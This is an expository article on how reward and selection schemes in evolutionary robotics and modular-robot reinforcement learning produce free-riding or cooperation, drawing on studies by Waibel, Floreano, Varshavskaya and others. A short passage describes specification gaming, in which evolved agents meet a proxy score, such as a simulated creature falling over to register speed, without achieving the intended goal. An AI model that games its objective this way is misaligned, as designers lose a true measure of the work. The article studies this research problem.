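# Selfish behaviour in evolved robot teams: how individual and collective fitness functions shape cooperation

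## How artificial evolution rewards a team of robots

Evolutionary robotics designs robots, most often their control programs, by imitating natural selection. A computer generates a batch of controllers at random, tries each one in a real or simulated robot, scores the robot's behaviour, and makes the next batch from altered copies of the controllers that scored well. Engineers use the method to find controllers they could not easily write by hand. Biologists use it to observe evolution under conditions they set, and Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, lists the evolution of altruism among the questions roboticists have modelled this way.

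In many of these experiments, several robots work together. The designer wants a good team, but some ways of scoring and copying the robots favour individuals that live off their team-mates' work or neglect the common task. Such robots are usually called "selfish", a word that refers to the effects of their behaviour, not to motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, biologists judge whether a behaviour is altruistic by its consequences for reproduction, regardless of any intentions behind it. The robots' controllers are in any case tiny. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe teams of foraging robots with fewer than 15 artificial neurons each.

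### From genome to behaviour

A robot's genome is a string of numbers or bits. It commonly stores the connection strengths of a neural network, a small set of connected computing units that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of their connections, adds the products and converts the sum to a value within a fixed range before passing it on. Changing one strength may make the robot turn slightly earlier or later at a wall, or not turn at all. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, used 32 connection strengths between −2 and 2 and encoded each in 8 bits, so each robot's genome was 256 bits long.

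Every bit is random at the start, so the robots behave randomly. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, describe the cycle that most researchers then run: test, evaluate, select, mutate and recombine, and repeat. The test is a trial of fixed length in an arena. Waibel and colleagues gave every team ten three-minute trials from random starting positions and averaged the results to reduce the effect of lucky starts. In the evaluation, a formula called the fitness function scores the robots' behaviour, and the computer uses the scores to choose which controllers to copy into the next generation.

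Copying usually involves some luck. Under fitness-proportionate selection, if robot *i* has scored $f_i$ points, each draw of a parent picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where the sum runs over the whole population. Researchers also call this roulette-wheel selection, because every robot owns a slice of the wheel as wide as its score. A robot with 9 points has three times the chance of a robot with 3, and the robot with 3 still has some chance. Doubling everybody's score changes nothing, so a robot that hands points to its rivals shrinks its own slice. Some researchers rank the population or stage small tournaments instead, two options that *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* sets beside the roulette wheel. Those methods need to know only who did better, not by how much.

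Two selected genomes then make a child. In the experiments of Waibel and colleagues, the program joined the front of one parent's bit string to the back of the other's in 5 per cent of cases (crossover). It then flipped each bit of the result with a probability of 5 per cent (mutation), which changed about 13 bits per genome on average.

Floreano and Keller describe a single-robot experiment that shows how much the evolutionary loop can achieve unaided. The robot had two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other, and the fitness function rewarded efficient movement around a looping maze. Within 100 generations, most robots in three separate populations of 80 drove without collisions. The robots could drive either way and nobody had specified a direction, but the best ones in all three populations drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that went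 the other way hit more corners and left fewer copies. The best robots also drove at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots ran into walls before detecting them.

### When the score is not the goal

A designer can score how a robot acts, for instance by giving points for turning when the front sensors detect something close. Or the designer can score only what the robot achieves, for instance by counting the objects at the nest when time runs out. In their survey, Nelson and colleagues note that scoring only achievements leaves evolution freer to find its own solution but often fails at the start. Random controllers bring no objects to the nest, so they all score zero and selection can't favour any of them. Designers therefore reward partial progress, such as getting nearer to a light. Nelson and colleagues warn that straight-line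 distance to the light may be a poor measure of progress in an arena with walls and corridors.

Distance to the light is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants but may not match it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its author intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an early case from the work of Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world in 1994. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions, but one experiment produced a tall, rigid body that reached a high velocity by falling over.

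A robot can free-ride only if it has teammates. Whether free-riding benefits it depends on how the designer divides fitness points and offspring among the members of the team.

### Points, parents and shared genomes

Suppose that two robots out of ten carry a heavy object home, and that the object is worth ten points. The program can give five points to each carrier, or one point to every member of the team. Waibel and colleagues tried both. This is credit allocation, the rule that says which team members receive the points for a result. Often the designer has little choice, because it is hard to observe or estimate how much each member contributed. Researchers call that difficulty the credit assignment problem, and equal shares are the easy way around it. (A more elaborate remedy, the difference reward, scores an agent by how much worse the team would have done without it.)

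After awarding points, the program chooses parents. Under individual selection, it draws single robots from the entire population, regardless of team. Under team selection, it adds up each team's points and draws each team with probability proportional to its total. If the team's members differ genetically, it then picks one at random to be the parent. The choice between these two methods is called the level of selection. It is easy to confuse with credit allocation, since "rewarding the team" could mean either one. When robots move the heavy object, their team's total rises by ten whether the carriers alone or all the members get the points, so credit allocation makes no difference under team selection. Under individual selection, the carriers gain an advantage over their team-mates only if they alone get the points.

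The remaining choice is team composition. In a homogeneous team, all members carry the same genome because the program makes one child and clones it until the team is full. In a heterogeneous team, the members are no more alike genetically than random members of the population. Both terms refer only to genes, so clones can still behave differently, for example because they start from different positions or learn different things during a trial. The members of a heterogeneous team may also have quite similar genomes if the rest of the population is just as similar.

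Researchers had used the four combinations of team composition and level of selection very unevenly. In the sample of earlier work that Waibel and colleagues charted in 2009, homogeneous teams (clones) with team selection have 37 entries and heterogeneous teams with individual selection have 19. Neither of the other two combinations has more than three, and a few works appear more than once. Researchers who explained their use of homogeneous teams said that they are easy to use, need fewer evaluations, scale up more easily and cope better when a member breaks down. Those who favoured heterogeneous teams cited their flexibility, especially in tasks where members should specialise. Few researchers discussed the level of selection.

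### What counts as cooperation

Waibel and colleagues defined cooperation as behaviour that increases the fitness of other agents. They called it altruistic cooperation, or altruism, when it also lowers the fitness of the agent that performs it. A year later, Floreano and Keller, two of the same three researchers, reserved "cooperation" for acts that benefit both sides, which excludes altruism. The wider definition suits robot teams better because a designer often cannot tell beforehand whether helping will lower the helper's fitness.

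Free-riding means taking a share of a benefit that others produce while contributing less than they do. Biologists have long worried about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator and so draw its attention to themselves. A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' alarms and runs less risk. If a single silent mutant appeared in a group made up entirely of callers, its descendants would gradually take over. Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within".

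Relatedness measures how much more genetically alike two interacting individuals are than two random members of the population. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set relatedness directly. Groups they filled at random had a relatedness of 0, and groups of eight clones had a relatedness of 1.

### Two teams with free-riders

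In a hypothetical example, two teams have four robots each. A cooperator earns 2 points for every member of its team, including itself. A free-rider earns 3 points for itself alone and still receives 2 points from each cooperator. Team A has three cooperators and one free-rider, while Team B has one cooperator and three free-riders.

In Team A, the cooperators' work earns each robot 6 points, so the cooperators finish with 6 and the free-rider with 9. The team's total is 27 and its average is 6.75. In Team B, the lone cooperator's work earns each robot 2 points, so it finishes with 2 and the free-riders with 5, for a total of 17 and an average of 4.25. Free-riders score 3 points more than their cooperating teammates in both teams, but the team with more cooperators has the higher total and average.

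The program now selects parents with probability proportional to points, of which the population has 44. Under individual selection, the cooperators have 6 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 20 points, so about 45 per cent of the parents will be cooperators, down from half. Under team selection, the program draws Team A with probability 27/44, about 61 per cent, and Team B about 39 per cent of the time. Three of the four robots in Team A are cooperators, compared with one of the four in Team B, so about 56 per cent of the parents will be cooperators. The robots' behaviour and points are the same in both cases, but the share of cooperators falls under individual selection and rises under team selection.

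Individual and team selection favour different behaviour only when the private job is worth between 2 and 8 points. Here it is worth 3, while a robot's own cooperative work brings it 2, so a robot that switches to free-riding gains 1 point and its three team-mates lose 6 between them. If the private job were worth only 1 point, the free-rider in Team A would still beat its team-mates by 7 to 6, but it would have scored 8 by cooperating. At that value, cooperators would hold 20 of the population's 36 points and would spread even under individual selection. If the private job were worth more than 8 points, free-riders would add more to the team's total than cooperators do, and team selection would favour them too.

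So doing better than its team-mates is not enough for a free-rider to spread. Biologists call help "weak altruism" when it leaves the helper worse off than those it helps but better off than if it had not helped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about whether this counts as altruism. Many regard it as self-interest, since it can spread among individuals who meet at random. The biologist David Sloan Wilson held that it spreads only because groups with more helpers outgrow the others.

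The result changes again when each team consists of clones. If the four cooperators form one team and the four free-riders the other, every cooperator scores 8 and every free-rider 3, for team totals of 32 and 12. Cooperators then supply 73 per cent of the parents, whether the program selects individual robots or whole teams. Waibel and colleagues explain why the two methods give the same result in general. Under roulette-wheel selection, a team's chance of being chosen equals the combined chances of its members, and in a homogeneous team all the members share one genome. They caution that the two methods may not be equivalent under other selection schemes, such as rank-based selection.

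| Team composition | Level of selection | Entries in the 2009 chart | Cooperators among the parents in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Team | 37 | 73% |
| Homogeneous | Individual | at most 3 | 73% |
| Heterogeneous | Team | at most 3 | 56% |
| Heterogeneous | Individual | 19 | 45% |

The gap between 73 and 56 per cent reflects a weakness of team selection in mixed teams. When Team A wins a draw, its free-rider is as likely to become the parent as any of the cooperators that made the team successful. Selection is slow to separate good genomes from bad ones because both kinds occur in good and bad teams. Individual selection has a more obvious problem in mixed teams. In the 2009 foraging experiments, it led robots to leave most of the heavy objects where they were.

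Cooperators can still succeed in mixed teams under individual selection. In the invented teams, cooperators and free-riders each have 1.5 cooperating team-mates on average, so both kinds benefit equally from cooperation. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, discusses a less even case from the philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Two groups have 100 members each, with 20 per cent altruists in one and 80 per cent in the other. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, and each altruist gives up 1 unit to spread 5 units over the rest of its group. Selfish members end up fitter than altruists in both groups, with 11.01 against 9.96 in the first and 14.04 against 12.99 in the second. Yet the altruists' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 51.6 per cent, even though each individual reproduces according to its own fitness. The average altruist has 67 other altruists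 among its 99 companions, while the average selfish member has only 32. Hamilton's rule, a formula from evolutionary biology, specifies how strong this bias must be for altruism to spread.

Sober and Wilson interpret their example as group selection outweighing selection within groups. Gildenhuys objects that their arithmetic includes no value for the fitness of a group, and that the result can be explained entirely by which individuals the altruists interact with. This objection is weaker for robot experiments with team selection, because the program computes a fitness for each team and uses it to choose the parents.

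## Modules of one robot rewarded for their own displacement

A single self-reconfiguring modular robot can also be a team. It consists of many identical modules, each with its own processor and motors, that join together and can change places. Engineers hope such robots will reshape themselves for new tasks and replace their own broken parts. Each module usually runs its own controller, so the designer has to decide whether to reward a module for what it does or for what the whole robot does.

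In *Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning Through Agreement*, Varshavskaya, Kaelbling and Rus compared the two options in simulation. Their robots had 15 or 20 modules and had to travel east.

The modules learn by reinforcement rather than evolution, so there is no population and no module leaves offspring. Each module tries out actions, receives a reward at the end of each trial and adjusts its own controller before the next. Like a fitness function, the reward determines which behaviour becomes more common, so the designer must still decide how to allocate credit. Under roulette-wheel selection, a robot can gain from a rival's low score, whereas a learning module gains nothing by outscoring its neighbours. It will therefore learn to free-ride only if free-riding raises its own reward.

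### How the robot moves and learns

The simulated modules are squares on a grid. A module can move only against other modules, either by sliding one cell along a row of them or by swinging around the corner of a neighbour. All the modules must stay connected, and at least one must touch the ground. A move that would break either rule fails, and the module loses its turn. The robot travels when modules from the rear climb over the others and come down at the front, a little like the tread of a tank.

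A module senses only whether each of the eight cells around it holds another module. Those eight bits allow 2⁸ = 256 different observations. For each one, the module has nine possible actions: it can try to move into any of the eight cells, or stay put. Its controller is therefore a table of 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. If θ(*o*, *a*) is the number for action *a* under observation *o*, the module picks that action with probability

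$$\pi(a\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta\theta(o,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\theta(o,a')}}.$$

A module is more likely to choose an action with a higher number, and the parameter β sets how strong this bias is. The researchers raised β from 1 to 3 during training so that the modules explored widely at first and less later.

A trial, or episode, lasts 50 time steps for the 15-module robot. At the end, module *i* receives the local reward

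$$R_i = x_i(T)-x_i(0),$$

which is how many cells east of its starting position it has finished. It then updates every entry in its table:

$$\Delta\theta(o,a)=\eta\,R_i\,\big[C(o,a)-\pi(a\mid o)\,N(o)\big].$$

*N*(*o*) is the number of times the module met observation *o*, *C*(*o*, *a*) is the number of times it responded with action *a*, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the number of times the module took the action minus the number expected under its policy. Suppose a module met one observation ten times, with a 20 per cent chance of moving east each time, and moved east four times instead of the expected two. If it finished five cells further east and the learning rate is 0.01, the entry rises by 0.01 × 5 × (4 − 2) = 0.1, and the module becomes more likely to move east after that observation. If it finished where it started, the reward is zero and none of the 2,304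 entries changes.

The researchers called this algorithm DGAPS, for distributed gradient ascent in policy space. Leonid Peshkin, who developed the original method, proved that separate learners make the same updates as one central learner if they all have the same experience and reward, but modules that learn from their own displacement have different experiences and rewards.

Varshavskaya (2007) nevertheless makes a reasonable argument for the local reward in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Self-Reconfiguring Modular Robots*. The modules can't separate, so no module can get far ahead of the rest, and over a long enough journey every module's displacement approaches the robot's. The program also shuffled the modules' starting positions before each episode, so each had the same chance of starting at the edge.

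### What happened under each reward

With purely local rewards, the behaviour of 15 modules was still close to random after 100,000 episodes. The researchers tested ten learned policies ten times each, and in all 100 runs the robot reached a shape from which it made no further progress.

They then gave every module the mean of the 15 local rewards, which equals the displacement of the robot's centre of mass. With this shared reward, the robot got stuck in an average of 0.4 out of ten runs. Each module still learned only from its own observations and actions, so the improvement came from the change in reward.

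A real robot of this kind would have no central computer to work out the mean, so the researchers also had the modules calculate a common value by talking to their neighbours. In each round, a module with *n* neighbours replaces its reward with the average of its own value and theirs:

$$R_i\leftarrow\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(R_i+\sum_{m=1}^{n}R_m\Big).$$

After enough rounds of exchanging values, all the modules hold the same value. When they exchanged values during the episode, which usually ended before they reached agreement, the robot got stuck in an average of 0.5 out of ten runs, far fewer than with no agreement. When they continued at the end of the episode until the values settled, the average fell to 0.2.

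Sharing experience as well as rewards made learning much faster. The modules averaged their counts of observations and actions in the same way, and the researchers raised the learning rate to compensate. Fifteen modules then learned within roughly 10,000 episodes, about as quickly as a central learner with access to everything.

| What the modules learned from | Stuck, 15 modules | Stuck, 20 modules |
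|---|---|---|
| Own reward, own experience | 10 | 10 |
| Mean reward, own experience | 0.4 | no result given |
| Neighbours' averaged rewards, exchanged during the episode | 0.5 | no result given |
| Neighbours' averaged rewards, settled at the end | 0.2 | no result given |
| Averaged rewards and averaged experience | 1.1 | 6 |
| Central learner with all rewards and experience | 0.1 | 5 |

*Average number of stuck runs out of ten. The episodes lasted 50 steps for 15 modules and 100 steps for 20.*

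The results for 20 modules are much weaker. Averaging both rewards and experience still left the robot stuck in six runs out of ten, and the central learner left it stuck in five. Since the central learner already has all the rewards, sharing them can't be a complete remedy.

Averaging also changed how the larger robot walked. The central learner usually unfolded it into a long strip two modules thick, while modules that averaged with their neighbours learned more compact gaits and covered less ground. This happened because the averaging formula, once the values settle, gives a module with *n* neighbours a weight of *n* + 1, so one surrounded by four others counts two and a half times as much as one at the tip of a chain. The agreed value is therefore a proxy for the robot's displacement that favours robots whose modules stay close together.

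### The arm that leads nowhere

When the robot gets stuck, a few modules have typically moved out in front to form an arm pointing east, while the rest remain in a block behind them. Varshavskaya, Kaelbling and Rus explain in *Automated Design of Adaptive Controllers for Modular Robots using Reinforcement Learning* that the arm persists because a module on it can increase its reward only by moving further out. For the robot to walk, some modules would have to step down and back to build a base under the arm, but stepping back immediately lowers the reward.

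In the researchers' example, 15 modules start as a five-by-three rectangle and five of them form an arm. The other ten score zero because they never had a chance to move. A module with a single neighbour has a reward of 5. The researchers give the mean reward as 2.4 and the value the modules reach by averaging with their neighbours as 0.63, and attribute the difference to the low weight of the modules in the arm. They expected the lower value to discourage arms, because a smaller reward means smaller updates towards the behaviour that produced it. The test runs did not support this, since robots given the exact mean got stuck about as rarely as robots whose modules averaged with their neighbours.

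The figures in this example are hard to reconcile. If the 15 modules moved a mean of 2.4 cells, they moved 36 in total, an average of 7.2 for each of the five that moved, but the module picked out as a high scorer moved only 5. The numbers make more sense if 2.4 is the mean for the five moving modules alone. The mean for the whole robot would then be 0.8, which the weights could plausibly reduce to 0.63. Such a small difference would also help to explain why neighbour averaging did not prevent more arms than the exact mean did.

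The ten modules behind the arm show why the local reward teaches so little. Early in training, most modules sit inside the body and can only stay put until those on the outside learn to move away. Their reward is zero, so they make no updates. Varshavskaya and her co-authors note that a module might even have an ideal policy and still score nothing because of the others' bad choices. Raising the learning rate did not help the basic algorithm, which is unsurprising where the rate multiplies a reward of zero.

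### A misleading signal or free-riding?

The evidence is against interpreting the arm as selfish modules rushing ahead and leaving the others behind, and the researchers do not describe it that way. The idle modules in the block are not free-riding, since they receive nothing. The modules in the arm rely on the block to hold them up, but the modules in the block give up no reward by supporting them. Arms also appeared when a central learner controlled all 20 modules and gave them a common reward, so they do not depend on a conflict between individual and common interests.

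The common reward comes closer to allowing free-riding, because it credits a module that never moved with the progress of those that did. Yet it was with this reward that the robot learned to walk. The bracket in the update rule limits the harm from undeserved credit. If a module's actions don't affect the reward, it takes each action more often than expected in some episodes and less often in others, and the resulting changes tend to cancel out. Actions that help the robot coincide with higher rewards and gradually become more likely.

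The best evidence that the modules lacked information, more than an incentive to cooperate, comes from experiments that kept the local reward. In one of these, Varshavskaya and colleagues started 15 modules off with two rules of thumb: go up if all your neighbours are on your right, and go down if they are all on your left. The robot got stuck in 1.2 runs out of ten instead of all ten. In another, a module could attempt only legal moves and had to wait if the module below it had no support. That reduced the figure to 1.3, or to 0.9 when the request for support travelled all the way down the column. If walking had gone against the modules' individual rewards, these hints should have helped less, since the modules could have learned to disregard the two rules of thumb. (The rules started with very high values in the table, though, which would have made them slow to unlearn.)

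Hints were less effective for 20 modules. With episodes of 100 steps, the two rules alone left the robot stuck in 9.9 runs out of ten. Adding the legal-move restriction and the full check for support reduced this to 1.3. The designers could make even the larger robot walk with a purely local reward, but they had to supply much of the solution themselves.

A more recent experiment with separate robots also suggests that the effect of a self-interested reward depends on the learning algorithm. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) compares a difference reward with a reward that counts only a robot's own time spent free of collisions. One algorithm did much worse under the self-interested reward, while another, which splits what it learns into modules, did as well as it had under the difference reward. The researchers had no explanation for this, so it is unclear whether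 the result would hold in other tasks.

Modules' interests do conflict when a robot has to change from one shape into another. *Learning to Self-Reconfigure for Freeform Modular Robots via Altruism Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes training spherical modules that can roll over one another and attach at any point. Each module earned rewards for approaching its own place in the new shape and making the right connections. When modules learned separately, each headed for its target "quickly and selfishly", in the researchers' words. Two modules might aim for the same spot, one might leave a gap that split the robot, or a newly formed part might shut another module out. A module can help its neighbours by taking a detour, but it then takes longer to reach its own place.

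Wu and colleagues therefore added the neighbours' rewards to each module's own:

$$R_i^{\text{total}}=R_i+\alpha_i\,\bar R_{\text{neighbours}}.$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ lies between −1 and 1. At 0, only the module's own reward counts, and near 1, its neighbours' average reward counts about as much as its own. A second layer of training adjusts each module's factor to maximise the average reward across all modules. In simulation, modules trained this way reconfigured faster and more accurately than those using the comparison methods.

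They also argue that reconfiguration is a social dilemma, in which uncooperative behaviour brings short-term gains but leaves every module worse off. Their diagram only partly supports this, because it compares modules trained with a factor of 1 to modules trained with −1. A factor of −1 rewards a module for its neighbours' losses, which is closer to spite than to indifference. A separate test with a range of fixed factors is more relevant to ordinary self-interest. In that test, performance peaked at a particular level of altruism.

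### Modules that the others carry

A module in the sliding robot can't free-ride for long. If it never moves, it acts as an anchor, because the others can't travel further from it than a connected chain will reach. By contrast, in a body whose modules stay joined in the same arrangement, such as a walking robot with motorised joints, an idle module travels with the rest. If the designer rewards each module for its own displacement, the idle module scores about as well as one that helps move the body.

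Suppose eight joined modules each add 3 centimetres to the distance the robot covers. When all of them work, every module travels 24 centimetres. When one stops, they all travel 21. The idle module travels as far as the others but less far than if it had worked, so a learning module that can detect the difference should start moving again. Individual selection among modules within the body would not favour working, because idle and working modules would have equal fitness.

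Real free-riding appears when the designer deducts points for the energy a module uses. Suppose each centimetre earns a point and a working module loses 4 points for energy. A module that works alongside seven others scores 24 − 4 = 20. If it stops, it scores 21 while the others drop to 17. Each module therefore gains by stopping, whatever the others do, but if all of them stop they score nothing. This happens because own displacement is effectively a shared reward, while the energy deduction applies only to the module that does the work.

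### Rewarding the whole robot

Christensen, Schultz and Stoy (2013), in *A distributed and morphology-independent strategy for adaptive locomotion in self-reconfigurable modular robots*, made the shared reward explicit. They worked with ATRON modules, which have two hemispheres that can rotate against each other. In the basic experiments, a module had three options: stop in its home position, make a full clockwise turn or make a full anticlockwise turn. Every seven seconds, each module received the same reward,

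$$R=\frac{|p_{t+T}-p_t|}{T},$$

where *p* is the position of the robot's centre of mass and *T* is seven seconds. The reward is thus the robot's velocity. The modules did not know where in the body they were or what the others were doing. Each kept an estimate of how good its three options were, moved the estimate for the latest one a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, and chose the best-rated option most of the time.

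This was enough for small robots to learn to move. The researchers simulated seven body shapes with 3 to 12 modules. Robots with six of these shapes found the best known way of moving in 96 per cent of trials, in less than 15 minutes on average. The seventh was a snake, for which the researchers knew of no good gait using those three actions. The method also worked on physical robots, with an overhead camera measuring their velocity. In five trials each, a three-module robot with two wheels took about five minutes on average to learn to move, and a four-legged robot with eight active modules took about 15 minutes. When the researchers disabled a leg module in simulation, the other modules adjusted and the robot regained speed.

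A module could always stop moving and still receive the full reward. This did not matter much in a small robot, because one idle leg slowed the whole body enough for the module to detect the loss. A single module has less effect in a larger body. Christensen and colleagues demonstrated this with millipede-like robots by starting from the best known gait and reversing one leg at a time. Each reversal clearly slowed a robot with six legs, but with 20 legs the drop in speed was small compared with the ordinary noise in the reward.

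Each additional module added about 52 seconds to the learning time, which is manageable. The more serious problem was that large robots lost what they had learned. The estimates for a module's different actions became almost identical, so a small disturbance could make it switch to a worse action. With more than 50 modules, this was more likely than not to happen within two hours. Varshavskaya illustrates the difficulty with a comparison from the researcher David Wolpert, who likened learning from a shared reward to deciding what to do by looking at gross domestic product. A module can influence a local reward more easily, but in the sliding robot that reward was usually zero.

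Some designers avoid the problem by training modules before they join. *Multi-Modal Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Modular Reconfigurable Lunar Robots* (2025) describes robots with wheel bases, steering limbs and manipulation limbs. Each type of module learns its own policy from its own reward, and the robot combines the policies when it is in use. A wheel trained separately from an arm cannot free-ride on it during training, but the wheel's reward does not directly measure how well the two work together. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, likewise reward single modules for rolling and turning, and use separate rewards for behaviours such as walking and self-righting.

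### One genome for the whole body

Another solution is to use evolution with the whole robot, rather than each module, as the unit that reproduces. Haasdijk, Rusu and Eiben (2010), in *HyperNEAT for Locomotion Control in Modular Robots*, gave all 14 modules of a four-legged robot the same genome. A hip and a backbone segment may need to move differently, so identical controllers could be a handicap. The genome therefore encoded a network that took a module's position in the body as part of its input and produced the connection strengths for that module's controller.

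The fitness function scored the whole robot, mainly on how far it ended up from its starting point after 20 seconds, with a penalty for roundabout routes and a small bonus for keeping the body off the floor. The program copied only the shared genome, so no module could outreproduce another. In 25 evolutionary runs, the researchers saw smooth, regular gaits, and some robots lifted a leg higher to clear a brick. Waibel and colleagues had found that homogeneous teams had an advantage in cooperative tasks. The researchers cited this result but cautioned that extending it to the modules of one body might be "tenuous". They did not test modules with separate genomes or individual rewards, so they could not determine whether it applies.

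Kvalsund, Glette and Veenstra (2022), in *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology*, compared four ways of controlling the modules of robots whose bodies also evolved. The simplest moved each joint in a regular wave. The second used one large neural network for the whole robot, and the third used a separate small network for each module. In the fourth, the "copy controller", the robot had two small networks, and each module ran a copy of one of them. In all four cases, fitness was the distance the whole robot travelled, and whole robots reproduced. The study therefore varied how much the modules' controllers had in common, but did not compare individual and team rewards.

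After 500 generations in each of 64 runs per method, the robots with copied controllers had travelled significantly further than those with any of the other three methods. Kvalsund and colleagues suggest that copies are easier to synchronise and that a newly added module can start with a controller that already works elsewhere in the body. Copying also left far fewer parameters to evolve, with 136 across the two networks, compared with about 400 for an average robot with separate networks and about 2,100 for the central network.

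The researchers also saw motionless modules in robots with wave controllers or a central network, and sometimes in robots with a separate network for each module. Robots with copied controllers moved most of their modules. Fitness depended on how far the whole robot travelled, so a motionless module could survive as long as the rest of the body moved well. Some may have been useful as supports or as weight in the right place. Copying probably makes idleness more harmful to fitness, because a network that keeps one module still may do the same to every other module that runs it.

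## Foraging robots that stop carrying the heavy tokens

Unlike a module, which can't leave the body it belongs to, a free-moving robot can abandon a joint task and earn points on its own. Waibel and colleagues gave their foraging robots this choice in an arena with some tokens that one robot could move and others that needed two. They varied the rules for awarding points and choosing parents to see which tokens the robots would bring home.

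### Two sizes of token

Ten robots, each 2 centimetres wide and 4 centimetres tall, shared a 50-centimetre square arena. One wall was white and the rest were black, and a token counted once it reached a 4-centimetre strip along the white wall. A single robot could move a small token, but at least two had to line up against a large one to move it together. The robots had infrared sensors that detected objects up to 3 centimetres away, another sensor mounted high enough to detect walls and other robots over the tokens, and a simple camera for finding the white wall.

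The researchers set three tasks. In individual foraging, the arena held six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that carried it. In cooperative foraging, it held four large tokens, each of which gave one point to every member of the team, including robots that had not helped move it. In altruistic foraging, the arena held six small and four large tokens, and the same scoring rules applied.

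Waibel and colleagues simulated each task with homogeneous and heterogeneous teams, under individual and team selection. Each of the 12 experiments had 20 runs, in which 100 teams evolved over 300 generations. They then tested the best team from the last generation of each run in 1,000 more trials and compared the scores.

### What each token pays

Suppose that robot *i* brings home $s_i$ small tokens and that its team brings home *L* large ones. In the third task, the robot's score and the team's total are

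$$f_i=s_i+L,\qquad F=\sum_{i=1}^{10}f_i=S+10L,$$

where *S* is the number of small tokens the whole team collects. A team that clears the arena gets 46 points. With only the four large tokens it would get 40, and with only the six small ones it would get 6. Even allowing for the two robots that each large token needs, it adds five points to the team's total per carrier, compared with one for a small token. A designer who wants a high total should therefore want the robots to deal with the large tokens first.

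Within a team, however, the large tokens have no effect on who is ahead. The difference between two team-mates is

$$f_i-f_j=s_i-s_j,$$

because both receive the same *L* points. Suppose robots A and B deliver a large token, C delivers a small one and the other seven deliver nothing. A and B finish with 1 point each, and so do the seven idle robots, but C finishes with 2. C added 1 point to the team's total of 11, while A and B added 5 each. C is free-riding, and so are the idle robots, but only C scores more than the robots that did most of the work.

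Waibel and colleagues write that robots that did not cooperate always had higher fitness than their cooperating team-mates. This is strictly true only if the non-cooperators use the time to collect more small tokens. A robot that ignores the large tokens and just drives around ties with the carriers. The disadvantage of cooperating is also relative, because a robot that helps with a large token gains 1 point, as it would for a small token, but so do all nine team-mates. It earns fewer points than it would have from small tokens only if the large token takes longer, for example because the robot must wait for a partner. This makes the behaviour closer to weak altruism than to outright self-sacrifice.

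### When robots can work alone

In individual foraging, heterogeneous teams under individual selection did best, collecting every token in most trials. (Waibel and colleagues give six tokens in their description of the task but ten in their results.) Homogeneous teams did significantly worse, with no clear difference between individual and team selection, and heterogeneous teams under team selection did worst.

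The winning heterogeneous teams seem to have done better because evolution could try more genomes. A population of 100 heterogeneous teams contains 1,000 different genomes, whereas 100 teams of clones contain only 100. Teams of clones allow each genome to be measured more accurately, because ten robots use it at once, but that advantage seems to have mattered less in this task.

To check this, the researchers cut the heterogeneous population to 100 robots and gave each homogeneous team one trial instead of ten. Both populations then had 100 genomes per generation, each tested ten times, either in ten clones during one trial or in one robot over ten trials. Heterogeneous teams under individual selection lost their advantage. Heterogeneous teams under team selection still performed worst, so a shortage of genomes could not explain their poor results.

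### When robots have to work together

In cooperative foraging, the order reversed and homogeneous teams did better, with their best scores up to 70 per cent above those of heterogeneous teams. The level of selection made no significant difference to either kind of team.

For heterogeneous teams, this follows from how points are awarded. All members of a team have the same score, so drawing a robot in proportion to its own points is equivalent to drawing a team in proportion to its total and then picking one member at random. Individual selection is therefore team selection in effect, and a robot that carried tokens is no more likely to be selected than a teammate that got in the way.

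Equalising the number of genomes did not close the gap this time, so the researchers also changed the scoring to reward only the two robots that carried a large token. Each received five points, which kept the token's total value at ten. In heterogeneous teams, individual selection now worked better than team selection because it could favour the robots that had earned the points. Homogeneous teams still performed better than heterogeneous ones.

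Waibel and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because heterogeneous teams faced a harder search, though they did not test this separately. A robot in such a team has to coordinate with nine different partners and gets new ones in the next generation, while a clone only has to work with copies of itself. The gap is hard to attribute to selfishness, because the arena contained no small tokens to draw a robot away and robots that stood by earned nothing.

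### When robots can choose

When both sizes of token were available, homogeneous teams again scored higher than heterogeneous ones. Among heterogeneous teams, the level of selection made no significant difference to the score. A designer who looked only at team fitness could easily have missed that the two levels of selection had produced different behaviour.

Under individual selection, heterogeneous teams collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Teams in the other three combinations of composition and selection collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. Heterogeneous teams under team selection still did not do much better than those under individual selection, even though a large token adds ten times as much to the total. Presumably the team-selected robots were less capable foragers.

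The two control experiments gave much the same results as they had in cooperative foraging. Equalising the number of genomes did not remove the differences in performance. When the researchers also rewarded only the carriers, heterogeneous teams did better under individual selection than under team selection, but worse than teams of clones. All the teams achieved a smaller share of the possible points than in cooperative foraging, perhaps because the extra tokens cluttered the arena and made the large ones harder to move.

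### Why team selection struggles with heterogeneous teams

Team selection removes the reward for outscoring one's team-mates, and it led heterogeneous teams to favour the large tokens. However, it also rewards members of a good team that perform poorly, as in the hypothetical example of Teams A and B.

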